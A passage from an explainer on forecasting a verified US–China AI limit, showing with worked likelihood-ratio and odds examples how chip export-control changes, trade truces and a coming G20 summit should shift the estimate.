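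Chip deliveries show whether a legal change had any effect, but if they stop, the forecaster has to find out who stopped them. Fudan University researchers complained that American officials blamed uncertain chip sales on Chinese buyers' reluctance and left out Washington's own licensing conditions and security reviews. Both governments had made the sales harder. Deliveries can also lag behind the law. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, so chips that reach a data centre in mid-December do not show that BIS has relaxed the rule.

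### Turning the answers into a number

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the move if an agreement is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no agreement is coming. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that a verified limit has a 10 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain a limit and 900 do not. Suppose Washington tightens the controls next year in 40 per cent of the futures with a limit and 50 per cent of those without one, a ratio of 0.8. A tightening then occurs in 40 futures with a limit and 450 without, so after a tightening the chance of a limit is 40 out of 490, or about 8.2 per cent.

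The calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

odds after the move = odds before the move × likelihood ratio

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying the odds by a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.167. The chance is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds, or about 14.3 per cent.

A rare move that is 1.5 times as likely if a limit is coming as if one is not raises the forecast exactly as much as a common move with the same ratio. The absence of a move can also be evidence. In the example with 1,000 futures, no tightening occurs in 60 futures with a limit and 450 without, so a year without tightening would raise the forecast to 11.8 per cent.

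### Setting a range when no limit exists

Nobody can calculate the numerator of the ratio for a verified limit from the record. The two governments have never agreed on such a limit, so there are no cases in which to count how often Washington tightened or loosened the controls beforehand. The six joint steps on AI since 2022 can't be used instead, because none required either country to accept inspection or give up much.

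The record helps estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a tightening when no limit is on the way. Washington made seven main tightenings in the 50 months to early December 2026. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six months would be about 57 per cent. Even if a tightening were certain on the way to a limit, the ratio would be at most 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75. A ratio as low as 0.5 would mean that a tightening was only half as likely on the way to a limit. That drop seems too large, because Washington kept tightening while it prepared earlier steps on AI. A drop to 45 per cent is easier to defend and gives a ratio of about 0.8.

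A forecaster can also check the estimate against the competing arguments about trust, leverage and separation. They might judge that a tightening has a ratio of 0.6 if trust matters most, 1.2 if leverage does, and 1 if chips and AI safety are separate issues. With weights of 30, 20 and 50 per cent, the average is 0.92. The weights are judgements, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree.

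Forecasting sites can also ask directly how likely an agreement is with and without a given policy change. In one pair of questions, Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance if Washington banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 per cent if it did neither. The condition was met and no treaty followed, but that outcome was likely under either forecast. Only 11 people took part. A similar pair about the next chip rule, with more forecasters, would still be more useful than a general forecast because it would show how much they think the rule changes the chance of an agreement.

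The estimated likelihood ratio should be a range, centred close to 1 unless there is a specific reason to move it. A ratio of 0.8 lowers a forecast of 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent. Few forecasters could say whether they should have started at 8, 10 or 12 per cent, so the revision is smaller than the uncertainty in their starting figure.

### Three kinds of change

The ranges below are judgements about a verified limit by the end of 2028.

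| Change in the controls | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional loosening | 0.9–1.2 | 9.1–11.8% |
| Tightening for enforcement | 0.8–1.05 | 8.2–10.4% |
| Loosening written into an AI agreement that falls short of a verified limit | 2–5 | 18.2–35.7% |

The H200 rule of January 2026 is the model for an **unconditional loosening**. A loosening may show that a president is willing to overrule Congress on chips, which a future bargain would require, and it might slightly reduce Chinese suspicion. Those effects support a ratio as high as 1.2. But a loosening also weakens American leverage, which supports a ratio as low as 0.9. The H200 rule contained no condition on AI safety, and Beijing kept most of the chips out, so a ratio of about 1 is easiest to defend in that case.

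The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened the controls to improve enforcement. It closed a gap that BIS had worried about for at least 18 months, and a scandal probably determined its timing. Washington might well have issued the rule whether or not a limit on AI was coming, so the likelihood ratio should be near 1. The range extends further below 1 than above it because Beijing could become more suspicious of American proposals and send less useful delegations. The upper end allows for licences that Washington could trade later and better records of who uses the chips, both of which could help an agreement.

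A tightening meant to force an AI agreement, such as the trade throttling that Salib proposes, would need a different range, because it would make both a refusal and serious negotiations more likely. On the day of the announcement, multiplying the odds of an agreement by anything from 0.7 to 2 would be defensible, which would move a 10 per cent forecast to between 7.2 and 18.2 per cent. Beijing's response would then matter more to the forecast than the threat itself.

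**A loosening written into an AI agreement.** Suppose Washington licensed more H200s and Beijing agreed in the same text to have its most capable models tested before release. Neither government has done anything like this, so the chance of it by 2028 might be 5 per cent if no verified limit is coming. If a limit is coming, the chance is perhaps 10 to 25 per cent, because a smaller exchange like this would be a natural earlier step. It is not higher because the governments could reach a limit without trading chips. Dividing 10 and 25 by 5 gives the likelihood ratio of 2 to 5.

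The lower end of the range fits an agreement with vague AI commitments or a loosening that Congress could easily block. The upper end requires a defined commitment, some means of checking it, and delivery of the chips. If the text of the agreement contains a verified limit, the question resolves as yes.

### Common errors

A forecaster can count one episode several times by treating related events as separate evidence. In autumn 2025 Washington issued the affiliates rule, Beijing restricted rare earths and the two leaders agreed a truce. Someone who gave these events likelihood ratios of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.5 would have moved from 10 per cent to 8.2, then 6.6, then 9.6 within about a month. But once Washington had issued the rule, Chinese retaliation was likely whether or not an AI limit was coming, so the retaliation should have had a ratio close to 1.

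The truce mostly reversed the escalation that led to it. Reuters' *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025) judged that it broadly returned relations to where they had stood before the tariffs of April 2025. Asia Society likewise observed that many of the truce's terms removed, delayed or reduced recently added restrictions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Between Tactical Easing and Strategic Confrontation* describes Beijing's delay of its rare-earth controls as leverage held back rather than a concession. It is better to give the escalation and the truce together a single likelihood ratio, which for a limit on AI would be about 1.

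News coverage can also make one decision look like several. On 9 November 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) covered minerals, while *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) covered tariffs and blacklisted companies. *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (AsiaOne, 2026) covered the truce as a whole. A reader who treated these as three pieces of good news, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have raised a forecast of 10 per cent to 16.1 per cent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced the extension on 23 September, so the November coverage added almost no new evidence.

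A forecaster who picks the time window after seeing the dates can make the H200 rule's loosening of the controls look useless or productive. No joint step on AI came within 90 days of the rule, but the agreement to restart talks came after 120 days. For the remote-access rule, a forecaster could decide now to count any joint AI step or cancelled AI meeting up to 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, and not change that window later.

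Forecasters can go wrong by treating headlines as if they were the law. The Manifold market on chips has "removal of chips sanction" in its title, so someone who had read that Washington was letting Nvidia sell the H200 might have bet on yes. But the market's rules require Washington to lift its controls on current-generation, high-performance chips, and they exclude minor exceptions for older ones. Chinese protests can mislead in the same way, as when the commerce ministry objected in June 2026 to a requirement that dated from 2023.

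**Treating talks as limits.** *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports two real results of the September summit, but neither restricts what an AI company may build. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the kind of dialogue they recommend "is not a negotiation at all", and they point out that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. A new round of talks can raise the forecast for a limit a little, but it cannot settle the question. A round that the governments scheduled months earlier gives forecasters little new information when it takes place.

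### The calendar to February 2027

President Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Xi's attendance should not change the forecast much, because Patrick (2026) had already reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington was planning the summit around a meeting between the two leaders.

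It is useful to write down the possible outcomes before the leaders meet. The chances in this table are illustrative.

| Outcome at the G20 | Chance if a limit is coming | Chance if not | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments announce negotiations on a defined AI limit | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 21.7% |
| Both publish the same principle on military AI | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 13.5% |
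| General remarks on AI, or a date for more talks | 69% | 73% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| No mention of AI, or no meeting | 12% | 15% | 0.8 | 8.2% |

The four new forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average 10 per cent again. They have to, because anyone who expected the summit to raise the forecast on average should raise it today. So a forecaster who would raise the forecast after good news must lower it slightly after an ordinary meeting.

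The other events have fewer likely surprises:

| Date | Event | Outcome | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce expires | Another short extension | About 1 | 10% |
| | | Truce lapses, but AI talks continue | 0.85–1 | 8.6–10% |
| | | Renewed truce includes a defined AI commitment by both sides | 1.5–3 | 14.3–25% |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the remote-access rule | Companies ask for changes | 1 | 10% |
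| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for existing data-centre services | BIS applies the rule and AI talks continue | About 1 | 10% |
| | | Beijing cancels an AI meeting in protest | 0.6–0.8 | 6.3–8.2% |
| | | BIS relaxes the rule in return for a published Chinese commitment on AI | 2–5 | 18.2–35.7% |

Another short extension of the truce would surprise few people. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* reports that when Bessent announced the current extension, he said Washington was open to either continuing the arrangement or making a larger deal. He did not promise a larger deal by January. If the truce lapses, the return of both sides' suspended controls would be one event, even if it made separate headlines for a week.

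Comments are due by 19 January, but the rule is already in force and BIS does not have to answer them by any particular date. Companies' requests will show what the companies want, not what either government wants. If BIS later changes the threshold, the forecaster can treat that as a new move and ask the five questions again.

The February deadline is a better test of Beijing's intentions, because the commerce ministry made its threat conditional on Washington keeping the restrictions. If Beijing retaliates only in trade, the AI forecast should barely change. A cancelled AI meeting would justify the cut shown in the table, because Beijing is not known to have cancelled one over chips before.

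Congress could act before any of the January dates if negotiators settle the annual defence bill in December, as they did in 2025. If the final text keeps the AI OVERWATCH Act, trading chips for AI limits would become harder. A ratio of 0.9 to 1 seems fair, since most ways of reaching a limit do not depend on such a trade. If negotiators drop the act, the forecast should barely change.
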